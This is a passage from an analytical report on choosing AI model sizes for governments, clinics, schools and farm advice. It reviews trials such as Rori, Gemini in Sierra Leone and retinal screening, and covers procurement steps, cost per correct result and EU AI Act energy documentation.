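Hamburg and Munich, two of Germany's richest cities, rented commercial models instead, although Hamburg also plans to run some locally. Munich gives away its software, and Stuttgart already uses it. Baden-Württemberg also gives away its system, F13. Such free software saves a small council the work of building an application, but the council still has to connect the software to a model on its own server or in the cloud.

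Austria launched GovGPT in July 2026. In its press release, APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026), the government promised less routine work and more time for specialist tasks, but a promise made at launch does not show that GovGPT has achieved either. News.at's *Neue KI-Anwendung soll Verwaltung unterstützen* (2026) gives a target of about 250,000 public employees by the end of the year. Digital Austria's government document describes the European models as a shared service to which others can be added if needed.

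ADLER is the project closest to a small model on an ordinary office device. In this project, Bundesdruckerei is investigating whether staff can process restricted documents on their computers without sending the documents over a network. The company lists energy efficiency among the benefits it hopes to achieve.

### Publicly funded models

Some governments have paid for models of their own. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses Switzerland's Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION, and some of its authors took part in those projects. Both families include versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and only the 8-billion versions suit an ordinary laptop.

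In the German benchmark, Apertus 70B came third in question answering, within the 16-way tie, and tenth in summarising. Apertus 8B did not reach the top ten in any of the three main tasks. Both models are unusually well documented. Apertus 70B scored 38 out of 42 for transparency, the highest of all 39 models, and Apertus 8B came second with 32, against an average of 27. Good documentation matters to an authority that has to explain to a court or a parliament what data its model was trained on.

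Public money and a local origin don't guarantee a good model. The German government funded OpenGPT-X, the project that produced Teuken 7B. According to a 2025 study for Germany's digital ministry, the BMDS, Teuken was supposed to perform much better than comparable models in some European languages. Across the three German tasks it averaged 0.476, compared with 0.696 for Google's slightly larger Gemma 2 9B. Part of the reason is that Teuken can read only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so long documents were cut short for the benchmark. An office with long documents would have the same problem.

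The case for a public model is stronger in languages that companies neglect. SEA-LION covers Burmese, Filipino, Khmer, Lao and Tamil, among others, and Lu and colleagues say that many global models handle these languages poorly. They also describe models for Indian languages from Sarvam AI and the research group AI4Bharat, and Malaysia's ILMU, which they say beats global models on tests in Malay. Such tests are a reason to try these models in an office, but they are weak evidence of how well a model would summarise a land dispute or explain a benefit rule.

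Governments can also combine a rented model with their own records. Lu and colleagues give the example of SkillsFuture Singapore, a training agency that analyses 30,000 customer cases every quarter. It rents a language model but keeps the cases in a private database, and both run in an environment it controls. The agency reportedly processes the data 62.5 times faster than before. That figure measures only speed, and an agency considering the same approach would also need to know how often the analysis is wrong.

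## AI in clinics, schools and farm advice

Clinics, schools and farm services in poor countries have produced stronger evidence on AI than government offices. Researchers have tested several tools in randomised trials, where chance decides who gets the tool, some with impressive results. But many of the tools were large models run in distant data centres, or programs that analyse images, so the trials provide little evidence about small language models.

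### Which small AI is small?

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, said in a press release that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI (World Bank, 2026). The *World Development Report* only partly supports this, because two of the five examples of small AI it lists run on large models in the cloud.

| Application | What it does | Kind of model | Where it runs |
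|---|---|---|---|
| Nuru | diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf | small, predictive | phone, offline |
| Cough Against TB | screens for tuberculosis from a cough | small, predictive | phone, offline |
| PROMPTS | answers new and expectant mothers' questions in Swahili | small language model | its own server, by text |
| Rori | teaches mathematics | large language model | cloud, by text |
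| Ask Viamo Anything | answers spoken questions | large language model | cloud, by voice call |

Of the tools described here, only Nuru and Cough Against TB work without a signal, and neither uses a language model. Each does one job and picks from a short list of answers, so its model can be small enough to run on a phone. They are evidence that small models can bring AI to places where a remote service would fail.

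The World Bank's short brief *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) credits "lightweight AI tutors" with gains of about a year of schooling. That matches the result for Rori, although Rori is lightweight only in what it requires of the phone.

The evidence for the two offline apps is about accuracy. Nuru identified diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural extension officers, the advisers who visit farms. The comparison is useful because these officers are farmers' realistic alternative to the app, but it doesn't show that farmers who used Nuru saved more of their crop.

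### Eye screening in Bangladesh

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which treatment can often prevent if someone finds the damage early. According to the World Bank, AI screening in Bangladesh increased the number of patients screened per day by 39.5 per cent, but the original study measured specialist clinic productivity, not the number of patients screened. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, tested the LumineticsCore program at one non-profit hospital with three retina specialists. An operator photographs the patient's retinas, which takes about ten minutes, and within a minute the program reports whether the patient needs a specialist.

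All 993 participants had the AI examination. On 51 randomly chosen clinic days, staff acted on the result and sent patients home if the program found no disease. On the other 54 days, every participant saw a specialist whatever the result. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetes patients per hour of specialist time on the first set of days and 1.14 on the second, a difference of 40 per cent. For all the clinic's patients, including those without diabetes, the difference was about 21 per cent.

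Specialists saw 1.12 diabetes patients an hour both on AI days (858 patients in 763 hours) and on the others (920 in 819 hours). The whole gain came from the 331 patients who went home without seeing a specialist. That is still valuable in a clinic with more patients than it can see, because other patients took their places. But the number of eye treatments the clinic scheduled per day did not rise (0.61 on AI days and 0.70 on the others, a difference that could easily be chance).

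The program flagged 93.9 per cent of the patients whom human graders found to have disease and cleared 84.0 per cent of the rest. These rates imply that about five of the 331 patients sent home had disease that needed a specialist. As a precaution, the clinic advised all 331 to have an eye examination after three months instead of the usual twelve.

The paper gives neither the model's size nor its price, and doesn't say whether the images were analysed at the hospital or on the manufacturer's servers. Its productivity measure also leaves out the operators' time. At least one author is affiliated with the manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics. The trial is good evidence that an image model can relieve scarce specialists, but it can't show whether a small model would be enough.

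Conditions in the clinic can matter as much as the model. LumineticsCore could not grade the photographs of 3 per cent of participants. According to the World Bank, the Google Health tool mentioned earlier rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the lighting differed from that in its training images. The Bangladeshi hospital dilated every participant's pupils with eye drops. This probably helped, but a busy village clinic might skip it.

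Faster results can also help. In Rwanda, patients were 30 per cent more likely to follow up a referral when AI graded their retinal images than when they had to wait for a human grader.

### Tuberculosis screening

Tuberculosis is curable but kills more than a million people a year, partly because many cases go undetected. The World Bank reports that Cough Against TB, an app developed by Wadhwani AI, correctly flagged nine in ten people who had the disease. The World Bank's source is the developer's website, and the figure leaves out how often the app flags healthy people. If 10 people in a village of 1,000 had tuberculosis and the app wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the rest, it would find nine of the ten cases but also send 198 healthy people for a confirmatory test. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many tests the nearest laboratory can do.

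More evidence supports programs that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Low-income countries together have fewer than 1,000 radiologists. The World Health Organization has recommended this software as an alternative to a human reader since 2021, and a trial in Malawi found that it helped patients start treatment. The software can also detect tuberculosis in people who do not yet have a cough or fever.

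The cost of using AI depends on what a clinic already has. An Indian government assessment found that a program called qXR was cheaper and more accurate than radiologists at clinics in the state of Maharashtra. In Nigeria, health workers took portable X-ray machines with AI software to temporary screening camps, where the alternative was to ask people about their symptoms. They found only eight more cases by adding the X-rays, and the machines and software licences raised the cost significantly.

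Finding the eight cases may help more than eight people, because people who don't know they are ill can infect others. A smaller model would have done little to reduce the Nigerian budget, since the main expenses were the machine and the licence. But running the model on a portable device can extend screening to more places. According to the Bank's brief, handheld devices allow screening without constant broadband, so a team can work in villages that a remote service could not cover.

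### Language models in clinics

Language models have done less well in front-line care so far. They can answer examination questions and diagnose written practice cases about as well as general physicians, but real clinics are harder. The World Bank summarises three African studies:

- **Kenya:** In a clinical trial, a language model gave health workers alerts and feedback. Their records improved and they followed guidelines on drugs and doses more closely, but patients' health did not improve significantly.
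- **Nigeria:** A model did not reliably notice diagnoses that health workers had missed. The workers found its advice helpful but could not easily tell good advice from bad.
- **Rwanda:** Researchers wanted a model to decide on referrals from recordings of consultations. Nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

A larger model might have identified more of the missed diagnoses in Nigeria, but it could not have recovered what the microphone did not pick up in Rwanda. The model in Nigeria also received only the health worker's notes and had no local or seasonal information about which diseases were spreading.

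PROMPTS, the Kenyan service for mothers, has better results and runs on a small model, UlizaLlama, which is a Swahili adaptation of Meta's Llama. In a trial across 40 health facilities, women with access to PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often than women without it, and more than 3 million people have since enrolled. The trial looks like the best evidence for a small language model in health care, but it tested the whole service, including its routine messages. The women may also have used an earlier system, because the results appeared in February 2025, only six months after the developer announced a version of the model in five African languages.

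None of these studies compared a small offline language model with a large hosted one on the same patients' questions. The World Bank cites a direct comparison from another field, in which a small model trained to flag hate speech on Nigerian Twitter did better than a much larger one. Flagging a post is a narrow task with few possible answers, like classifying a photo of a leaf or an X-ray. Advising a mother about a fever is much more open-ended, and general tests in African languages suggest a small model would make more mistakes there. A health service would need to compare the two models' error rates on its own patients' questions, in the language they use, and count dangerous errors separately.

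### Mathematics tutors in Ghana and Sierra Leone

Rori, a math tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp, is probably the most quoted success of small AI. It has more than 500 short lessons with practice questions and hints, and uses language models to interpret what pupils write. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested it in 11 schools in Ghana that belong to Rising Academies, the network that created it. Pupils in five of the schools used Rori on a phone for an hour a week during study periods.

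Between February and August 2023, pupils with Rori gained 5.13 points on a 35-question test, while pupils in the other six schools gained 2.12. The difference is 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread). Henkel and colleagues consider this roughly equal to an extra year of learning, because it exceeds the other pupils' gain from normal lessons. They estimate that the language model, phone and mobile data together cost about $5 per pupil a year.

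The result is less certain than it looks. The team analysed the scores as if chance had assigned each pupil separately, when in fact it had assigned whole schools. Pupils in one school tend to resemble each other, so 477 pupils in 11 schools provide less information than 477 unrelated pupils. The team's next trial, registered as the AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024), gives a correlation of 0.09 within groups, based on the 2023 data. With about 43 pupils per school, the usual correction is:

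√(1 + 42 × 0.09) ≈ 2.2

The margin of error is therefore about 2.2 times wider than in the original analysis, or roughly 3 points either way. The best estimate is still a gain of 3 points, but the evidence for it is now borderline.

A quarter of the pupils also missed the final test (30 per cent of those with Rori and 20 per cent of the others). Pupils with Rori got an extra hour of mathematics a week, so the trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of more practice.

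The first trial was closely supervised, with frequent visits to check that schools followed the plan. The next was planned for 2025 with government schools and less supervision, but with 17 schools it could reliably detect only effects of 0.49 standard deviations or more. *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes a full trial with 45 schools and about 8,100 pupils. That trial should settle much more than the first one did.

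The best test of an AI tutor in a poor country used one of the most capable models available at the time. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone in late 2025. Half of the 48 classrooms were randomly assigned to use Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The pupils worked in pairs on a tablet or desktop computer, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later with Gemini 3.0 Pro, both of which run in Google's data centres.

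| | Rori in Ghana | Gemini in Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Device | phone | shared tablet or desktop computer |
| Use | 1 hour a week for several months | 1.5 hours a week for eight weeks |
| Compared with | the same lessons without the extra hour | ordinary lessons of the same length |
| Teacher's role | present to help with technical problems | planned and led each lesson |
| Gain | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.26 standard deviations |

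Gemini replaced part of the normal lessons, so extra teaching time can't explain the gain. The Google team registered its analysis in advance, and an independent company set and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The best estimate is a gain that would move a pupil from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile, but the range of uncertainty is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations.

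Google equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of learning. Henkel and colleagues found a larger effect in Ghana but equate it with less learning time. The two teams converted their results differently, so "years of learning" is a poor unit for comparing them.

Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. Google estimated that the effect rose by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in a pupil's starting score. That implies a gain of about 0.45 for a pupil one standard deviation above average, but only 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below. This makes the tool a poor fit for a school that wants to help pupils who have fallen behind.

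The large model was probably a small part of the cost. Pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages. If Gemini wrote half of them, and each reply used 2,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, the replies would cost about $1,600 at the large commercial model's prices in the earlier office example. That is less than $2 for each of the 871 pupils in Gemini classrooms. The schools also needed a computer for every two pupils, a day's training for each teacher and, during the trial, a monitor at each school who charged the devices and fixed problems.

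At 3.91 Wh per reply, the earlier estimate for a long reasoning query, Gemini would have used about 0.25 kWh per pupil over the whole trial. A 100-watt desktop computer shared by two pupils for 15 hours uses 0.75 kWh per pupil. Pupils with tablets needed much less, but a smaller model would not have saved much electricity in schools with desktops.

The trial is the strongest counterexample to the idea that poor schools need small models. No classroom used a small model, though, so the trial doesn't show that one would have done worse. More than three quarters of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions, and a good small model might do that well enough. More than two thirds of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack a dependable connection, so they could not have used Gemini.

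Teachers' involvement and the tool's design may matter more than the model's size. The World Bank cites a review of six studies in five countries in which AI tutoring raised scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations, well below the results in Ghana and Sierra Leone. In one of the studies, from Türkiye, pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot and then lost access to it did worse than pupils who had never had one. A version with safeguards largely avoided this.

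In a project in Brazil, teachers used software to grade essays automatically and spent more time discussing structure and argument. Their pupils did better in a college entrance examination. Researchers have since built a small version that works without reliable internet, but the better examination results came from the earlier software.

### Forecasts and advice for farmers

In a passage about AI weather forecasting, the World Bank cites a trial in the Indian state of Telangana as evidence that forecasts are valuable, but the trial's forecast does not appear to have come from AI. It came from Germany's Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which uses "semi-empirical modeling frameworks" and satellite data, according to Global Issues' *India's Farmers Could Use Better Monsoon Forecasts* (2024).

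The trial is still useful because it shows what farmers do with a good forecast. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers' in India* describes how researchers told farmers in 100 villages in May 2022 when the monsoon would probably arrive, and compared them with farmers in 100 other villages. Farmers who had expected the rain earlier than forecast planted 22 per cent less land, while those who had expected it later planted 21 per cent more. Food consumption per person rose by 7 per cent. Floods made the effect on profits hard to measure.

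In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the forecasts combined two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a statistical model based on past rainfall records.

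The statistical model takes into account whether the rains have already begun, which every farmer knows. In one region, if the monsoon had not arrived by 26 June, historical averages would give a 9 per cent chance of it starting in the following week. The statistical model gives 42 per cent, because the season has to start in one of the remaining weeks. At longer lead times, the AI models alone did not reliably beat this simple method, so the team combined the two instead of sending out the AI forecasts by themselves. The combined forecast was about 15 per cent more accurate than the statistical model one week ahead, and still slightly more accurate four weeks ahead.

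These figures measure accuracy, not farmers' incomes. Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's profits can't show whether farmers benefit, because a farmer who buys drought-resistant seed after a warning may earn less in a normal year but still be better off with less risk. They recommend measuring whether farmers change their decisions, as the Telangana trial did.

Weather forecasting also fits neither kind of small AI in the table above. Training an AI weather model takes a lot of compute, but the World Bank says a laptop may be enough to run one. A weather service can make one forecast and send it to millions of people, so even a large model would use very little energy per farmer.

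Personal advice is different because each farmer's question needs its own answer. The World Bank estimates that visits from an adviser cost $30 to $35 per farmer a year, group video sessions about $3.50, and phone services with recorded messages as little as $0.15. It expects generative AI to reduce costs further, to less than $1 per conversation. But a single 20-cent conversation costs more than a year of the cheapest recorded messages, so AI has to give noticeably better advice to justify the extra cost.

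The evidence that AI advice helps farmers is mixed. Farmers who used an AI service called Virtual Agronomist in seven African countries had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who did not, but they chose to sign up and may already have been more skilled or better equipped. A randomised evaluation provides stronger evidence for a phone service in the Indian state of Odisha. It found that the service improved harvests, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. The service began in 2018 and added AI later, so AI can't account for all of the benefits.

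### How few studies measure outcomes

According to the World Bank, only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The figure comes from a 2026 study that searched more than 280,000 papers, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5, and found 9,762 on health interventions that use AI. The researchers then narrowed these down:

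1. About 22 per cent concerned tools for front-line staff who deal directly with patients.
2. Under 4 per cent had also tested the tool with real staff and patients.
3. Only 57 studies had done so in a poor country or another setting with few resources.
4. Of these, 17 measured whether the tool changed patients' health, or the amount, quality or cost of care.

Of the 57 relevant studies, 17 (30 per cent) measured outcomes. The Bank's figure of about 0.2 per cent is correct for 17 out of 9,762, but its wording makes the result sound worse than it is. Hospital tools and studies from well-resourced settings had been excluded before the last step of the search, and some of those studies may also have measured patients' health.

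Seventeen studies are very few for front-line health care in the world's poorer clinics, especially since they cover everything from X-ray software to chatbots. The World Bank expects many countries to invest for now in only a narrow set of applications that have strong evidence and a reliable cost analysis.

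## Choosing and buying a model of the right size

An institution can use published benchmarks to draw up a shortlist, but only a test on its own cases will show which models are good enough for the work. The cheapest model that passes is often a small one. However, the time staff spend correcting errors can make a cheap model expensive.

### A selection procedure

1. **Define the task and the cost of an error.** "Use AI for correspondence" is too vague to test, but "send each letter to one of 12 departments" is not. An error costs the staff time needed to fix it, plus any harm to the resident.
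2. **Measure how well staff do the task now.** In World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the full title of the *World Development Report 2026*, this is the starting point for deciding what performance to require of the AI.
3. **Collect a test set.** It should contain recent cases with known correct answers, including some rare and difficult ones. Nobody should use these cases to fine-tune a model.
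4. **Try the smallest plausible model first.** Move up in size until a model reaches the required accuracy, then test the next size up as well, in case the extra accuracy is worth its price.
5. **Calculate the cost and energy per correct result.**
6. **Check language, privacy, connection and maintenance.**

The test set has to be large enough to tell the models apart. If a model sorts 94 per cent of 300 letters correctly, its true accuracy could easily be 2.7 points higher or lower, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from a model that is 97 per cent accurate. With 1,000 letters, the margin is about 1.5 points. Labelling 1,000 letters takes about 17 hours at a minute each, and running them through the large commercial model in the earlier office example costs about $3.

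Detecting rare but dangerous errors takes more test cases. If a clinic's model makes no dangerous error in 300 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (3 ÷ 300).

### Sorting 50,000 letters

Suppose a municipal office receives 50,000 scanned letters a year. Each has about 1,000 tokens, and the model names a department in five. When it names the wrong one, staff spend ten minutes redirecting the letter, which costs $5 at $30 an hour. Since they eventually correct every error:

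cost per correctly delivered letter = cost of sorting + error rate × cost of correcting an error

The accuracy figures below are made up. The token prices come from the earlier office example.

| Option | Sorted correctly | Sorting, per year | Correcting errors, per year | Total | Per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks without AI, one minute per letter | 98% | $25,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $0.60 |
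| Small commercial model | 94% | $3 | $15,000 | $15,003 | $0.30 |
| Large commercial model | 97% | $154 | $7,500 | $7,654 | $0.15 |
| Small model fine-tuned on the office's letters | 98% | $1,500 | $5,000 | $6,500 | $0.13 |

The small commercial model saves $151 in tokens compared with the large one, but its extra errors cost $7,500. If the office compared only the models' price per correct answer, the small model would look more than 50 times cheaper.

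With these accuracy figures, the large model is the better choice whenever an error costs more than about 10 cents, or 12 seconds of staff time. The small model could still be better for a task such as drafting, where an official reads every answer anyway and can fix most mistakes while reading.

Energy use follows the same pattern. Sorting a letter takes an 8-billion-parameter model on a busy server about 0.005 Wh, by the SIMPLE formula described earlier. If the large model uses ten times as much, the difference over a year is 2.25 kWh. But ten minutes of work on a 50-watt laptop uses 8.3 Wh, so correcting the small model's 1,500 extra errors takes 12.5 kWh. (The comparison is less clear if the laptop would have been on anyway.)

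The cheapest option in the table is a small model that the office has fine-tuned. The $1,500 pays for 50 hours of staff time to prepare examples and maintain the system. An office that went straight to the large model would have missed this option. The fine-tuned model's accuracy could drop when residents start using a new form. If it fell to 95 per cent, the total cost would rise to $14,000, nearly twice that of the large model. The World Bank recommends software that tracks the share of cases in each category and alerts staff to sudden changes. In this office, a sudden rise in the share of letters sent to the housing department would prompt someone to check a sample.

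### Language, privacy, connection and maintenance

Some of these checks can rule out a model before anyone tests it. If the law forbids sending case files abroad, there is no point in testing a service that runs only in a foreign data centre. A reliable internet connection matters more for tasks that may be urgent, such as helping a patient with a fever, than for writing letters, which can wait until the internet returns.

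The test set should include every language that residents write in, and the office should test the exact version it will use, such as the 4-bit file. The office also needs a named person to maintain the system and a plan for when that person leaves. Commercial providers often replace a model version within months to about a year, according to Lu and colleagues, so the office should keep its test set and rerun it on each new version.

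### Buying, adapting or building

In their 2026 framework for governments, *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu and colleagues describe three main routes:

- **Buy:** pay by the token, or rent a private copy of a model.
- **Hybrid:** connect a rented model to the government's own documents, license a closed model and fine-tune it, or form a partnership that keeps the hardware and data in the country.
- **Build:** adapt an open model, or train one from scratch.

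One proposal is to judge each route on sovereignty, security, cost, economic development, available resources, national fit and how quickly the technology is changing, rather than recommend one route for every country.

"Build" covers projects of very different sizes. Singapore's SEA-LION team used about 1,350 hours of H100 time to continue training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on Southeast Asian languages. The Swiss team needed about 6 million chip-hours to train Apertus 70B from scratch. At the earlier example's rental price of $6.98 an hour, the SEA-LION training would cost about $9,400 and the Apertus training about $42 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. A university or national agency could afford the SEA-LION project even in a fairly poor country.

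The World Bank starts from the readiness of the individual agency, because a tax authority often has better data and systems than a local service office in the same country:

| Agency's digital readiness | Adopt an existing tool | Adapt a model to local data | Build an advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: partly on paper, little oversight | start here | targeted pilots | not recommended |
| Connected: working digital systems, some oversight | feasible | start here | rarely, with a strong case |
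| Advanced: skilled staff, well-connected data, strong controls | feasible | usual choice for many valuable uses | only for selected strategic projects |

Fine-tuning an open model counts as building in Lu and colleagues' framework and as adapting in the World Bank's, so two ministries could follow the same plan and describe it differently.

Lu and colleagues warn that a country that puts off learning to train models may find it harder to catch up later, even if computing gets cheaper. They call this "capability debt". The World Bank worries more about governments that skip stages for the sake of a visible national model. Both favour modest early investments, so they disagree mostly about how much a country should spend now to be able to train models later.

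SEA-LION's switch to adapting open models, described earlier, supports the World Bank's caution. But Lu and colleagues add that training the first version from scratch gave the team practical experience, and that Meta's licence for its first Llama model ruled out commercial use. For the fourth version, the publicly funded team moved from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion, a size that fits on one graphics card, because users in the region found smaller models cheaper to run.

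The World Bank's table is more useful to a town council or clinic, since national governments decide sovereignty and industrial policy. Lu and colleagues give the cautionary example of a legal chatbot that New York City developed for more than $600,000 and shut down because its advice was unreliable. They suggest that a good commercial model with retrieval may be safer when a government lacks the data and skills to build its own. Testing the chatbot on a few hundred real questions before launch would have cost little by comparison.

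### What a buyer can ask for

A supplier should be able to provide a model card, a standard summary of how a model works and what data its developers used. The World Bank also suggests an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured questionnaire about who the system affects and what could go wrong. Buyers can make both a condition of the contract, along with:

- the model's accuracy on the buyer's own test set, overall and for each group of residents
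- the average number of tokens per request, including hidden reasoning and background calls
- notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a model version
- the average energy per request, with the measurement boundary
- the right to export records, corrections and settings in a usable format
- freedom to use other suppliers and to put the contract out to tender again.

The export right protects against supplier lock-in. Small contracts limit the damage if a project fails. The World Bank cites studies in which one in six IT projects overran its budget by about 200 per cent. It recommends funding a small permanent team that improves a system continuously, instead of a large project that ends at launch.

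### The EU's energy documentation duty

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, and those authorities must keep it confidential. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current text.

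Companies that build products on a model receive a separate set of information, which does not have to include energy use. A council that buys the finished product has no right to the energy figure under these rules. The EU's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, shows who receives what:

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
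|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used for training, in MWh | on request | on request | no |
| Compute used to answer a benchmark task, in FLOP | on request | on request | no |
| Number of parameters | exact figure, on request | range, on request | range |
| Hardware needed to run the model | no | no | yes |

The form asks for the energy used in training but only the compute used in inference, so even the authorities don't learn from it how much electricity a request takes. Developers can enter "N/A" for training energy if their hardware supplier withholds the information needed. The European Commission can set a common measurement method. If it hasn't set one, developers must describe their own on the form.

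The duty also exempts open-source models whose parameters, architecture and usage information are public, unless they pose a "systemic risk" under the Act. The Act presumes that risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 14 times the compute used for the first Apertus 8B. Most small open models are therefore likely to be exempt. Anyone can still download such a model and measure its energy use while it runs, which makes the exemption less important.

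The EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). It postponed some parts of the Act but left the energy duty and the list of recipients unchanged. Public bodies that use AI must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the earlier text required them to ensure a sufficient level of it, according to the recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

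*EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that the AI Office could enforce the rules for new models from August 2026 and for existing ones from August 2027. Enforcement may improve the documentation that regulators see, but it won't give buyers access to it.

### Energy labels and procurement criteria

Verdadero and colleagues propose that governments reward efficient AI through their purchasing, and that models carry visible ratings like the energy labels on appliances. They also want developers to report energy, carbon and water use, with independent audits. The recommendation includes no threshold or test.

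AI Energy Score, described earlier, already rates models with stars based on their measured energy use, much like an appliance label. But language models, unlike refrigerators of the same size, may not do the same job. A label based on energy alone would probably favour a tiny model such as Gemma 2 2B, although fewer than half of its summaries in the German benchmark were in German. The stars also come from tests without batching. A buyer should use them only to choose between models that have already passed the accuracy test.

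Britain published a voluntary Data Centre Covenant in October 2026 (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, *Data centres*, 2026). Large developers get help with a faster grid connection if they meet its tests, which include high environmental standards. The covenant may affect how companies build data centres, but it isn't a criterion for buying AI and doesn't help a ministry choose between two models. The World Bank's list of features that governments could jointly require from AI suppliers covers portability, interoperability, auditability and data rights, but not energy. Neither UNESCO's proposal nor the British covenant shows what happens when a government scores AI bids on energy.

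Small institutions have good reasons not to use such criteria. A council with no technical staff can't check a supplier's energy figures, and a large supplier may decide that the contract isn't worth the paperwork. If the criteria carry much weight, they could also lead the council to choose a less accurate model, as in the letter-sorting example. The possible saving is tiny. At 0.34 Wh each, the 500,000 requests a year from the earlier office of 200 people use 170 kWh. That electricity costs $34 at $0.20 per kWh, less than the staff time for a two-hour energy questionnaire.

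Buyers can avoid the risk of choosing worse tools by setting the accuracy requirement first, then comparing energy per correct result only among the models that meet it. This comparison can often still save a lot of energy, since the Oxford study found large differences in energy use between models with similar scores.

The paperwork is a stronger objection, and the best answer is for large buyers to do it. At the same rate, a national service handling a billion requests a year would use 340 MWh, costing $68,000, and could justify a few days of an engineer's time. A health ministry or an association of municipalities could also negotiate for all its members. The World Bank points to Gavi, which pools poorer countries' demand for vaccines, as a model for joint AI purchasing. If a large buyer requires energy figures and publishes them, small councils can use them without asking for them.
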